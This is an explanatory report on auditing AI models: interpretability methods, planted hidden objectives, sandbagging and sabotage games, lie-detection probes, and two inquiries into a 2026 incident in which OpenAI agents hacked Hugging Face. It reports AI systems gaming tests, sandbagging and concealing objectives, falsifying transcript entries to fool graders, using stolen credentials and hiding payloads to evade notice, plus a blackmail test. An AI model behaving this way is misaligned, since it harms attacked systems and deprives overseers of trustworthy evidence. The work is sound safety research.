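| None | Austin |
| Suppress the "Dallas" features | Other state capitals |
| Suppress the "say a capital" features | Words that are not capitals |
| Replace the "Texas" features with "California" features | Sacramento |

The last change is the most convincing because nothing in the prompt mentions California, so the model must use the activations for the state as an intermediate step.

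Haiku's method for ordinary addition partly resembles the dial. For 36 + 59, one group of features estimates that the sum is near 92, while another computes its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked how the model had got the answer, its output described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but they found the same features as before and no sign of carrying. An auditor therefore can't rely on a model's own account of how it reached an answer.

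Lindsey and colleagues say that the method gave them a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, it captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The graphs don't explain why attention moves information from one word to another, because the method copies the attention patterns without analysing them. The published cases are also the successes. They prove that a certain mechanism exists, but a search that finds nothing says little, and the researchers warn that an audit using the method would very likely miss important problems. (Teams have also used sparse autoencoders in a timed search for an objective that others had planted in a model.)

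### Unspoken words in Claude's activations

The most striking results of 2026 came from a less detailed method, the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* introduced in July. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. Here it records how much a small change in each activation would raise or lower the chance that the model later outputs a given word. Averaging these rates over many prompts gives a pattern of activations for each word. The lens compares the model's current activations with these patterns and lists the words that match best.

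Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answers 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens detects it partway through the calculation. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. Replacing the "France" pattern with the one for "China" changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency, so all four calculations use the same pattern.

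These patterns make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, yet some tasks depend on them. When the researchers deleted the most active ones, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its success at multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero.

The lens has also been useful in safety tests. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read emails revealing that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. The model never threatened blackmail, but the lens listed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. When the researchers suppressed these and similar patterns, it sometimes did threaten blackmail. Its good behaviour may therefore have depended partly on signs that the situation was a test. Nobody could have learned this from its answers. The evidence isn't conclusive, because suppressing patterns can also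 disturb a model in other ways. The lens also finds only patterns that correspond to a single word in the model's vocabulary.

Other researchers train a language model to describe another model's activations in plain English. Astral Codex Ten recounts how Claude Mythos Preview came across the answers to a test it was taking. According to the interpreting model's description of its activations, Mythos would give the right answer but with low confidence, because high confidence would look suspicious. Mythos did answer that way. But the interpreter is itself opaque and tends to guess when it has little information. Anyone who relies on its descriptions therefore has to audit the interpreter instead, though that may be easier.

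### Should anyone still aim for full understanding?

Nanda, who led the work on modular addition, now publicly doubts the field's original aim. Wiblin, who interviewed him for the podcast *80,000 Hours*, reports that he considers the field's most ambitious vision probably dead and sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, 2025), a post Smith wrote with Nanda and six others, announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to problems it could help solve directly, and would measure its progress by experiment. In his December talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cited Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model recognises when it is being tested, where adding to or subtracting from the model's activations had worked better than complex methods.

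Anthropic's team has moved in the same direction. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team used to focus mainly on a complete account of how models work, but now prioritizes research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models write down less of their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out the steps, so people reading its text may miss more. Another reason is that Anthropic needs to find out why its models have misbehaved, including in cyberattacks on real systems.

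*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team writing in a personal capacity, argues for continuing these attempts. When two explanations predict the same behaviour, such as that a model is honest or only pretending to be, knowing the mechanism can show which is right. Knowing why a safety method works also helps predict whether it will work on future models. The post's best evidence comes from networks that OpenAI trained to have very few connections. Half a dozen neurons and attention channels explain some of their behaviours, whereas a 2022 explanation of a similarly complex behaviour in an ordinary small model needed more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each. But these are new networks built to be easier to understand, and according to the post, every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests of an explanation.

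A critic replied below the post that full understanding is unattainable because models absorb more detail from the world than anyone can keep in mind. Answering only specific questions wouldn't help, the critic argued, because being certain of an answer requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns it. The critic still wanted some people to pursue this research as a source of new tools. Another commenter warned that the practical approach could fail, because developers who train a model until a warning signal disappears may only teach it to represent the same thing in a form the signal misses.

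*AlgZoo*, a set of tiny networks that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released in January 2026, shows how far researchers are from full understanding. One family of networks has to find the second-largest number in a list. ARC asks whether an explanation can predict a network's accuracy from its weights, without running it on examples. For a network with 10 weights, ARC's researchers predicted an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. They believe they more or less understand a network with 32 weights. For one with 432 weights, they worked out what 5 of the 16 neurons do but could not explain why the network is right 95 per cent of the time.

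Nanda's network has about 500 times as many weights as the one ARC failed to explain. It was easier to explain because most of its neurons fall into five groups that do the same calculation at different frequencies. Nobody has found such repetition in ARC's network. ARC also sets a higher standard for explanations. It now hopes to automate predictions about networks, using methods that people may not be able to follow.

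Others think large models may be simpler than they look. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, Nick Cammarata of the start-up Goodfire re-examined a neuron in an old image-recognition network that responds to both cars and cats. He concluded that it detects a V shape common to both, and argued in a blog post that researchers have been misreading an underlying order. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the post little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01 per cent of a leading model's workings. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work.

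The dispute matters most to auditors when they want to rule something out. Partial methods were enough to show that Haiku uses an intermediate step representing Texas. Showing that a model has no hidden tendency to deceive would take something much closer to the understanding that ARC lacks of a network with 432 weights. Partial methods are still worth using, as long as nobody treats a clean result as proof of safety.

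### Who can look inside

Anyone with enough skill and computing power can do this work on a model with public weights. Anthropic released code for the Jacobian lens and helped set up an online demonstration with open models. *J-Space*, an article published on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model. ARC's networks are also public, and are small enough to study with little computing power.

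Only a company's staff and the people it invites can run these experiments on closed models such as Claude. Outsiders can browse the graphs that Anthropic published for Haiku and judge whether the labels seem fair, but they cannot trace a new prompt or repeat the California test. Anthropic also invited outside experts to comment on the Jacobian lens, and its *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes comments from Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists whose theory of consciousness inspired much of the research. Commentators can test the interpretation of a result, but their comments don't replace access to the model. If an outsider gets a different result on an open model, the cause may be an error in Anthropic's work or a difference between the models, and only someone with Claude's weights can find out which.

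## Searching for a hidden objective planted in a language model

The researchers who traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the behaviour they wanted to explain. An auditor who suspects that a model has a hidden objective, a goal it pursues without revealing it, does not know what the objective is or whether it exists. In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which describes an experiment on whether auditors can still find such an objective. In what they called an auditing game, one group trained a model with a secret objective, and four teams tried to find out what it was.

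### A model that plays to its graders

Companies train chatbots partly with a reward model, a second model that scores answers in place of human judges. Reward models have biases, and a chatbot can learn to exploit these instead of giving people good answers. Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude to do this. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, they taught it about 52 invented biases, for example that reward models give recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate, whatever the dish. They then trained it to hide its objective when anyone asked.

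Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training in a simplified form on an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. The model first learned about the biases from made-up documents and then practised exploiting most of them. It also exploited the five biases left out of the practice, so it had learned more than the specific behaviours it practised. One of the invented biases was against answers that blame a model's behaviour on flaws in its training, so the model had to conceal that it was aiming for a high score in order to get one.

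### Three teams that found it and one that did not

Three of the four teams received the model's weights and samples of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send prompts through an API and failed despite extensive efforts. Marks spoke of teams spending "a few days" on such audits.

Several techniques worked on this model. The training data included documents about the biases, so a team that noticed an odd habit could find an explanation by searching the data. Researchers also used sparse autoencoders to find features that became active when the model was exploiting a bias, even in reply to an innocent question. A third technique needed only the model's text. The model had been trained not to reveal its hidden objective when writing as the assistant, but it sometimes revealed it when researchers made it write the user's next message instead. This happened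 in only 1.2 per cent of attempts.

The team with API access could also see the odd behaviors, but it had no documents or features to connect them. It had to guess what chocolate in a recipe had in common with an unusual variable name in a program, and it could not confirm a correct guess by asking the model.

The game can't show which kind of access mattered most, because only four teams took part and the successful ones had both weights and data. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes their success largely to the data. The sparse autoencoder also had an advantage, since Anthropic had trained it on the same made-up documents. In the replication, an ordinary autoencoder still found a feature that was active during many different biases, but nobody tested whether auditors would have understood it. Getting the replicated model to write the user's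 message almost never revealed anything.

In July 2025, Anthropic gave the same game to an AI agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that the agent found the objective in 13 per cent of its attempts. It tended to fixate on its first idea. When another program pooled the findings of many agents working in parallel, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. The data search and the interpretability tools were again essential. These figures may be too favourable, because the researchers also used this game to develop the agent.

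### Games that include normal models

The 2025 game had only one model, so it could not measure how often auditors accuse a normal one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that could measure this, run by the UK's AI Security Institute and the research group FAR.AI. One team prepared five models. Two were sandbagging, meaning they did worse on tests of ability than they could have. The other three were normal, apart from some harmless odd habits.

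A second team of three or four people, with access to the models' internals, had 160 working hours to identify the sandbaggers, then another 80 hours when it could also retrain the models. It classified one of the five models correctly in the first stage and two in the second. Calling all five normal would have given three correct answers.

The team's confidence estimates were as poor as its accuracy. Taylor and Bloom report in *Auditing games for sandbagging paper* that the team put the chance of sandbagging above 90 per cent for all three normal models, but at 25 per cent for one of the real sandbaggers, which it called "the only model that should be deployed". Retraining was the most useful method. Training a sandbagging model on one correct example from a test was enough to restore its full performance on that test. But retraining sometimes improved normal models too, so it was better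 at removing sandbagging than at proving it.

Auditors did much better when the models did not conceal their objectives. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two normal ones. An automated auditor held about 2,100 conversations with the models. A researcher then had two hours to judge them, and classified all five correctly. The automated auditor's own summary and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two, including statements that they intended sabotage, but averaging across all the conversations obscured it. The researcher found this evidence by reading the conversations with the worst scores.

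### AuditBench and its 56 models

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but automated auditors can start afresh every time, so researchers can use them to compare tools on many models. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour in four ways, which gave 56 models. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it.

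Each model then went through one of two kinds of training against confessing. Sheshadri and colleagues report in a blog post that before this training, the models that had learned from documents confessed in about 51 per cent of tests and the others in about 9 per cent. The stronger kind of training reduced both figures to 2 per cent or less.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the model, and in most set-ups it had one more tool. It investigated each model 16 times per tool and made ten guesses at the end of each attempt. These are some of the results:

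| Extra tool | Attempts that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text outside the chat format, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's reply for it, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
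| Shifting the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

An attempt counted as a success if any of the ten guesses was right. In a real audit nobody has the answer, so the auditor would still have to work out which guess, if any, was right.

The best tools need only the model's text, which seems to contradict the 2025 game. Five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confessing, but lowered it by almost 4 points on models with the stronger training.

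The AuditBench agents scored low partly because they never saw the training data, which had helped the human teams. They also used their tools badly. In one model trained to cheat on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder found features for competitive programming problems, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Shifting activations towards honesty made models admit to faults they did not have, and the agents wasted time investigating them. The low scores therefore reflect the limits of these agents as much as those of white-box access, and a better auditor might get more from the same tools.

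Outsiders may not be able to use the three best tools, because all of them require an interface that lets the investigator control more than the user's messages, and some companies restrict this. For models that had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training, the average success rate was 22.2 per cent, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, likewise found that black-box audits missed a narrow trained loyalty when the auditors didn't know whom it served, and seldom found it even when they did.

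### From planted objectives to real ones

Marks hoped that companies would one day give new models to skilled auditors, whose failure to find a hidden goal would "provide some assurance". The amount depends on how often they would have found one. Let p be the probability of a hidden objective before the audit, and d the chance that the auditors find an objective that is there. If they never raise a false alarm, the probability after an audit that finds nothing is

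p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden objective before the audit. If the audit detects such objectives 60 per cent of the time, about the rate of AuditBench's best tool, a clean result lowers that chance to 4 per cent. If it detects them 20 per cent of the time, about the average on AuditBench's hardest models, the chance falls only to 8 per cent.

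Measuring d requires a planted objective, because somebody must know the correct answer. But d may be different for an objective that arises by itself. AuditBench acknowledges that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and fairly readable part of its internals. A goal that developed over months of varied training might be more diffuse. A planted objective may also leave documents in the training data that describe it. An accidental objective would have no such documents, although the data might still contain the examples that caused it.

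Planted behaviour can also be harder to find than behaviour a model develops on its own. Taylor and Bloom point out that their sandbagging models had learned to perform badly without reasoning about it. A model that decided by itself to sandbag would probably have to reason about when and how to do it, and people could catch it by reading that reasoning. But it might also adapt to the audit, which the planted models could not do.

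Small differences in how a bias is planted also affect audit results. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes an automated audit of 163 models with planted biases about race, gender or age in medical settings. The success of black-box audits had a correlation of 0.79 with how often the bias appeared explicitly in a model's output. A high success rate may therefore mean only that the researchers planted a bias that often appeared explicitly.

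Failures in these games are thus more informative than successes. A tool that misses a planted objective under good conditions deserves little trust on a real model, while one that finds it may still fail on a real model. Comparisons between tools are probably more reliable than their success rates, but AuditBench shows that the ranking of the tools can also change with the training method.

### Varying access, data and computing power together

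The games compared a few fixed kinds of access. In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues instead varied three resources together: how much of the model the auditor could see, how many queries the auditor could send, and how much computing power the auditor's tool had. The tool was a probe, a small neural network trained to answer the audit's question from the available evidence, and they measured its computing power by its size.

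At the lowest level of access, the probe saw only the model's final output. The researchers then added the scores behind that output, followed by the hidden layers (the layers between input and output), starting with the one closest to the output. For every combination of resources they trained and tested probes 64 times with different random choices. Combinations that perform equally well show how much of one resource can replace another. The researchers did this for three tasks:

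| Task | Models audited | Queries | Numbers in the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the parity gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Detect manipulated answers | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 |
| Detect lies | 4 language models with 24 to 72 billion weights | 100 to 3,000 per model | 1,200 to 30,000 |

For the parity gap, more queries helped most. With all but the smallest probes, going from 4 queries to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, which is a lot for an auditor whose tolerance is 0.05. Larger probes reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more access by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap depends only on the model's answers, so getting more answers helps more than seeing how the model arrived at a few of them.

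In the second task, a dishonest company answers a query with the model's response to a different input, chosen to reverse the answer. Goyal and colleagues measured success by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen manipulated answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. If a probe gives two manipulated answers scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two honest ones 0.7 and 0.2, the manipulated answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

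With only the model's yes or no, the AUROC stayed at about 0.5 regardless of the number of queries or the size of the probe. A "yes" contains no information about the application that produced it. The score behind the answer added 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the output 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. The layer nearest the input probably helped because it still holds information about the input that later layers have lost. Using more than about 100 queries per model helped little.

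An auditor who gets only yes-or-no answers from a lender therefore needs canaries, or some other source of true answers, to catch the lender cheating. Examining the model's internal activations is another way, but the experiment assumed that the company hands over real activations computed from the wrong input. A company might instead invent them. Goyal and colleagues expect this to be harder than changing a "no" to a "yes", because the invented activations would have to be consistent from layer to layer.

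### Detecting lies from activations

For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used Liars' Bench, a public collection of honest and dishonest replies by language models. A user asked whether a statement was true, and the model had hidden instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions.

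Giving the probe access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised its AUROC by about 0.13 on average. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. With one hidden layer, 100 labelled replies gave an AUROC of 0.92, while 3,000 replies without any hidden layer gave 0.90. Using one hidden layer and 3,000 replies together gave 0.98. Larger probes helped little.

The value of access varied by model. Probes that used only the text of the reply reached 0.91 on Google's Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral. Full access added 0.08 on Gemma and 0.21 on Mistral. A rule on access based on tests of Gemma would therefore give auditors of Mistral too little access.

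These figures apply to the kind of lie the probe was trained on. The researchers then tried the same probes on other kinds, such as a model denying that it knows something when a user has stated a harmful purpose. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For lies in which a model under pressure picks a different answer from its usual one, the AUROC was 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, no better than guessing. More training data usually made the results on new kinds of lie slightly worse, and more access also worsened them for some kinds. The probes may have learned to recognise traces of the instruction to lie rather than lying itself.

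This is a serious weakness for an audit, since a model with a hidden objective is unlikely to tell the kind of lie the auditor has practised detecting. In the sandbagging game, deception probes flagged one of the two sandbaggers but also flagged normal models. Training the probes on a wider range of lies might help. *Telling FIBS* (2026), whose data draw on four of the seven settings in Liars' Bench, reports probes that detect both sabotage and deception that a model does not put into words.

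Goyal and colleagues note that other methods might achieve more with the same resources, and that their first two tasks used very small classifiers with five inputs. They did not vary access to training data, which may have decided the 2025 game. Their results are still a reason not to set one level of access for all audits. A regulator that checks a lender's parity gap should ask for more queries before it asks for hidden layers, while one that suspects falsified answers should ask for hidden layers first.

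Companies may resist sharing activations from even one hidden layer of a language model, since activations so near the output could help someone recover secret weights, as logits did. But the lie-detection probes used only 256 numbers, which the researchers got by averaging the layer's activations over the reply and compressing the result. A company could compute these numbers itself and give the auditor nothing else, though the auditor would then have to trust that they came from the right model and reply.

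## Two outside investigations of the 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The organisers of an auditing game know the right answer and want the auditors to have a fair chance of finding it, but a company that has had a serious incident may not know everything that happened and may want to keep part of it private. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software, about 700 of its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. (An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, running programs and reading the results.) Two outside groups investigated. One worked in OpenAI's offices with records the company supplied, and the other used only what anyone could find on the internet.

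### Seven questions and six days

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the inquiry at OpenAI. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, joined them. They planned to stay two days at the end of July but spent six in total, because OpenAI invited them back after each of their first two reports. In the first, they raised questions about how OpenAI had put the data together, and in the second, they pointed out that the data were incomplete. They published their findings on 26 August.

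METR agreed with OpenAI on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and were they in use inside the company or only for testing?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they take steps to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the test itself contribute to their misbehaviour?

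OpenAI asked for the seventh question. The others resemble questions that METR had published a day before the agreement, in a proposal for investigating such incidents. The proposal also included questions about whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. The agreement left out these three questions, along with the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies.

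OpenAI also set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI reported that agents had been communicating without permission during training since May, and that they compromised more of its infrastructure after 13 July.

Nearly all of the seven questions are about the agents. The questions are good, and a six-day inquiry needs limits, but Kroll argued that accountability depends on the people who built a system and judged it good enough to use. The people at OpenAI who decided how to run and guard the test were mostly outside the agreed scope.

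### Checking the company's records

The investigators relied mainly on a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, and on about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works.

OpenAI chose the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a selection can show what the attackers did, but not how many agents stayed out of the attack. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them repeats, from a simple search for agents that had used the main message channel. The change matters for findings such as METR's estimate that more than 90 per cent of 533 agents already active on that channel soon joined the attack, because that share means little unless the sample includes agents that did not join.

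The investigators checked how complete the transcripts were by trying to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that wrote them. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95 per cent of the messages in the period. A sample of 100 is too small to determine the exact share. If 3 per cent of all messages came from missing agents, the chance of drawing none of them would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. Parts of many transcripts were also missing, so the investigators estimated that they had covered a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the channel.

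The transcripts did not show when each action took place, so the team estimated the times and checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers, but they could not search the company's systems themselves and had to request whatever they wanted. They also could not question the unreleased research model that accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either.

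OpenAI attested that it had removed nothing from the transcripts. The investigators saw no sign of removals, but they had no independent copy to compare the transcripts with.

### OpenAI's model as the reader

Many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens. Even at one million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would hold about a billion words, as many as 10,000 novels. Three people could not read that in six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI had already released. These agents, which often directed large groups of other agents, searched for patterns and picked out a few passages for the humans to check.

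The work used about $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI provided free. METR took no payment for the inquiry. OpenAI also had to turn off the model's security filters, which had interfered with the analysis, and it raised the rate limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. An investigator without the company's cooperation could hardly have done the same work, even with the transcripts.

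The AI readers were fast but unreliable. One missed a large amount of data when it prepared a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. In total, the AI readers wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and often failed to highlight the most important findings. METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that the inquiry would have been impossible in the time available without AI.

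GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with an innocent-looking description. GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second AI reader review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because other agents had approved the change. Such errors do more damage than random ones because they all make the report's account of the agents milder.

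GPT-5.6 Sol also had something like a conflict of interest, since about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident were copies of it. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they were not confident they would have noticed. Having another developer's model also read the transcripts would reduce this risk, though OpenAI would probably hesitate to show its models' raw reasoning to a rival's model.

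### Falsified entries in the transcripts

A transcript should list each command an agent ran and the result it got back. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the total, agents falsified some of these entries. In the reasoning the investigators saw, the agents wanted to fool the program that scored their test, not people, but the false entries can still mislead anyone who later relies on the transcripts.

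All the falsifications the investigators found were small experiments and easy to recognise. Cleverer ones would have been harder to find. The investigators argue that agents could not have gone straight from crude tests to tampering that leaves no trace, so they would have expected some cases in between, but saw none. This argument is reasonable, but it relies on the same AI readers that missed at least one falsification the investigators already knew about. METR therefore expects the true share to be somewhat above 7 per cent.

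The copy of the messages has a similar weakness. OpenAI made it on 20 July, a week after the period under study, and the investigators could not rule out that agents had edited or deleted messages before then. They thought this unlikely because the attempts they saw in the transcripts had failed.

In earlier audits, auditors had to consider that a company might falsify its answers. In this incident, the systems under investigation had altered part of the evidence, possibly without anyone at the company knowing. The best protection is a log that the agents cannot access, which a company has to set up before an incident.

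### What OpenAI could remove

The agreement let the investigators describe the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information from the published report. Their private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 quotations, citing its intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the unreleased model.

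According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted. This statement is useful because readers who cannot see the missing material at least learn whether the people who saw it think it matters.

OpenAI also commented on drafts, and the investigators changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. They acknowledge that they were under pressure, because METR depends on good relations with AI companies and they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident. They write that this affected their judgement calls in drafting and redaction, but they stand by their claims and conclusions. They also credit OpenAI with answering their questions openly, supplying more data whenever they found gaps, and giving them access while its own investigation was still under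 way.

No law obliged OpenAI to do any of this, and stricter terms might have produced no inquiry. The objection is that a company can use the same power to shape what the public learns. Experts told Reuters in October that without agreed standards and legislation, AI companies could dictate how outsiders examine them. The METR report lends this some support. It says that its authors' wish to keep companies cooperative influenced the text, and readers cannot tell which sentences this changed.

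### An inquiry from public links

The second inquiry had no agreement with OpenAI. Eight people wrote Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, which appeared on 25 September. Three of them, Alex Forman, Mishka Kharlov and Will Tom, work at the start-up Parse. On 11 September they learned that OpenAI's agents had tried to use Parse's product in June, and began looking for other traces.

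Some websites let people check whether a link is safe, and keep the results. In one such archive, the team found about a dozen links from a public link-shortening service. Each led to a piece of encoded text and the identifier of the next link. The team joined the pieces and decoded them into a program aimed at Hugging Face's internal network. A second chain mentioned an internal OpenAI system.

The team then scanned millions of the service's links from the time of the attack. Over two weeks they wrote software to follow the chains and decoded more than 80,000 payloads, the programs and data that the agents had cut into pieces. The agents had used hundreds of encodings. Some payloads were encrypted, and the team found the keys only in other chains.

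The payloads revealed previously undisclosed behaviour. Agents had ignored clear signs that the data they were taking was sensitive, searched Hugging Face's internal Slack messages, called credentials and server resources "LOOT", and tried to delete traces of their work.

Publishing such material is risky because the payloads contained Hugging Face's access keys and other sensitive data. The team told Hugging Face on 21 September and OpenAI on 24 September. Hugging Face replied that the payloads matched what it had found while responding to the incident and that it had revoked the keys in July. It knew that the agents had used link shorteners but did not know about this list of links, which had stayed public for more than two months. The team released a dataset without credentials, personal information or specific details of Hugging Face's systems, and at the company's request also removed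 the names of users and their projects. It did not name the link-shortening services or release anything it had not decoded.

These redactions protect Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, because someone could have misused a description of its systems. OpenAI, by contrast, withheld its agents' reasoning mainly to protect its own intellectual property.

### What each inquiry could establish

| | METR and Redwood | Swarm traces |
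|---|---|---|
| Evidence | About 1,300 transcripts, over 70,000 messages and files, nine interviews | Over 80,000 decoded payloads |
| Who selected it | OpenAI, partly at the investigators' request | The investigators |
| The agents' reasoning | Visible in the chain of thought | Visible only where a program or its labels hinted at it |
| The agents' actions | Recorded, with some gaps and falsified entries | Programs that agents tried to run, often without proof of the result |
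| Link to OpenAI's agents | Direct, from the company's records | Inferred from the contents, with Hugging Face confirming that they matched |
| Who asked for redactions | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
| Can readers check it? | Only through the quoted passages | Yes, in a redacted dataset |

Only the inquiry inside OpenAI could establish why the agents attacked. METR found that they recognised the attack as outside their task and carried it out mainly to learn how OpenAI would score the test. A program found on a public website shows what its author was trying to do to a server, but seldom why. The inquiry inside OpenAI could also count the agents and identify the models, although it relied on OpenAI to explain what those models were.

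Swarm traces could publish its evidence as well as its conclusions, so readers can download the payloads and check whether the team read them correctly. Readers of METR's report have to rely on 30 quotations, some paraphrases and the investigators' reputation. The Swarm traces team could also follow whatever it found, because nobody had agreed its questions in advance.

But public evidence of this kind depends on luck. The agents happened to use a service whose links anyone could open, another website had scanned a few of those links, and the founders of a start-up went looking. Most misbehaviour inside an AI company probably leaves no public trace, so the lack of one would be very weak evidence that nothing went wrong.

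The two collections would be more useful together, because if an agent falsified its transcript but left the program it actually ran on an outside website, the program could reveal the falsification. Only someone with access to both collections could match them, which at present means OpenAI or people it admits. Neither inquiry could establish whether OpenAI's precautions had been adequate. The question was outside the scope of METR's inquiry, and Swarm traces could not answer it from public links.

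### Offers of a desk inside the company

In September 2026, soon after details of the attack became public, the heads of leading AI companies offered outsiders a more permanent role as embedded evaluators, who work inside a company for weeks or months while employed by another organisation. Anthropic committed to stronger independent assessment, and on 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

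Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, had been arguing for this. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that outsiders usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Tests at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development, with a model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and nobody can test those by sending prompts. (In auditing games, too, teams with internal access found things that others missed, though not in every design.)

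In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published a day later, Apollo Research welcomed the promises but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators had too little access or too few resources, or if their findings had little influence on what a company decided to build. Apollo proposed that each evaluation try to verify or refute specific safety claims made by the developer. Evaluations would then be less likely to end in general remarks, and the developer would be on record as having made a claim that turned out to be true or false.

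### Trade secrets and the right to publish

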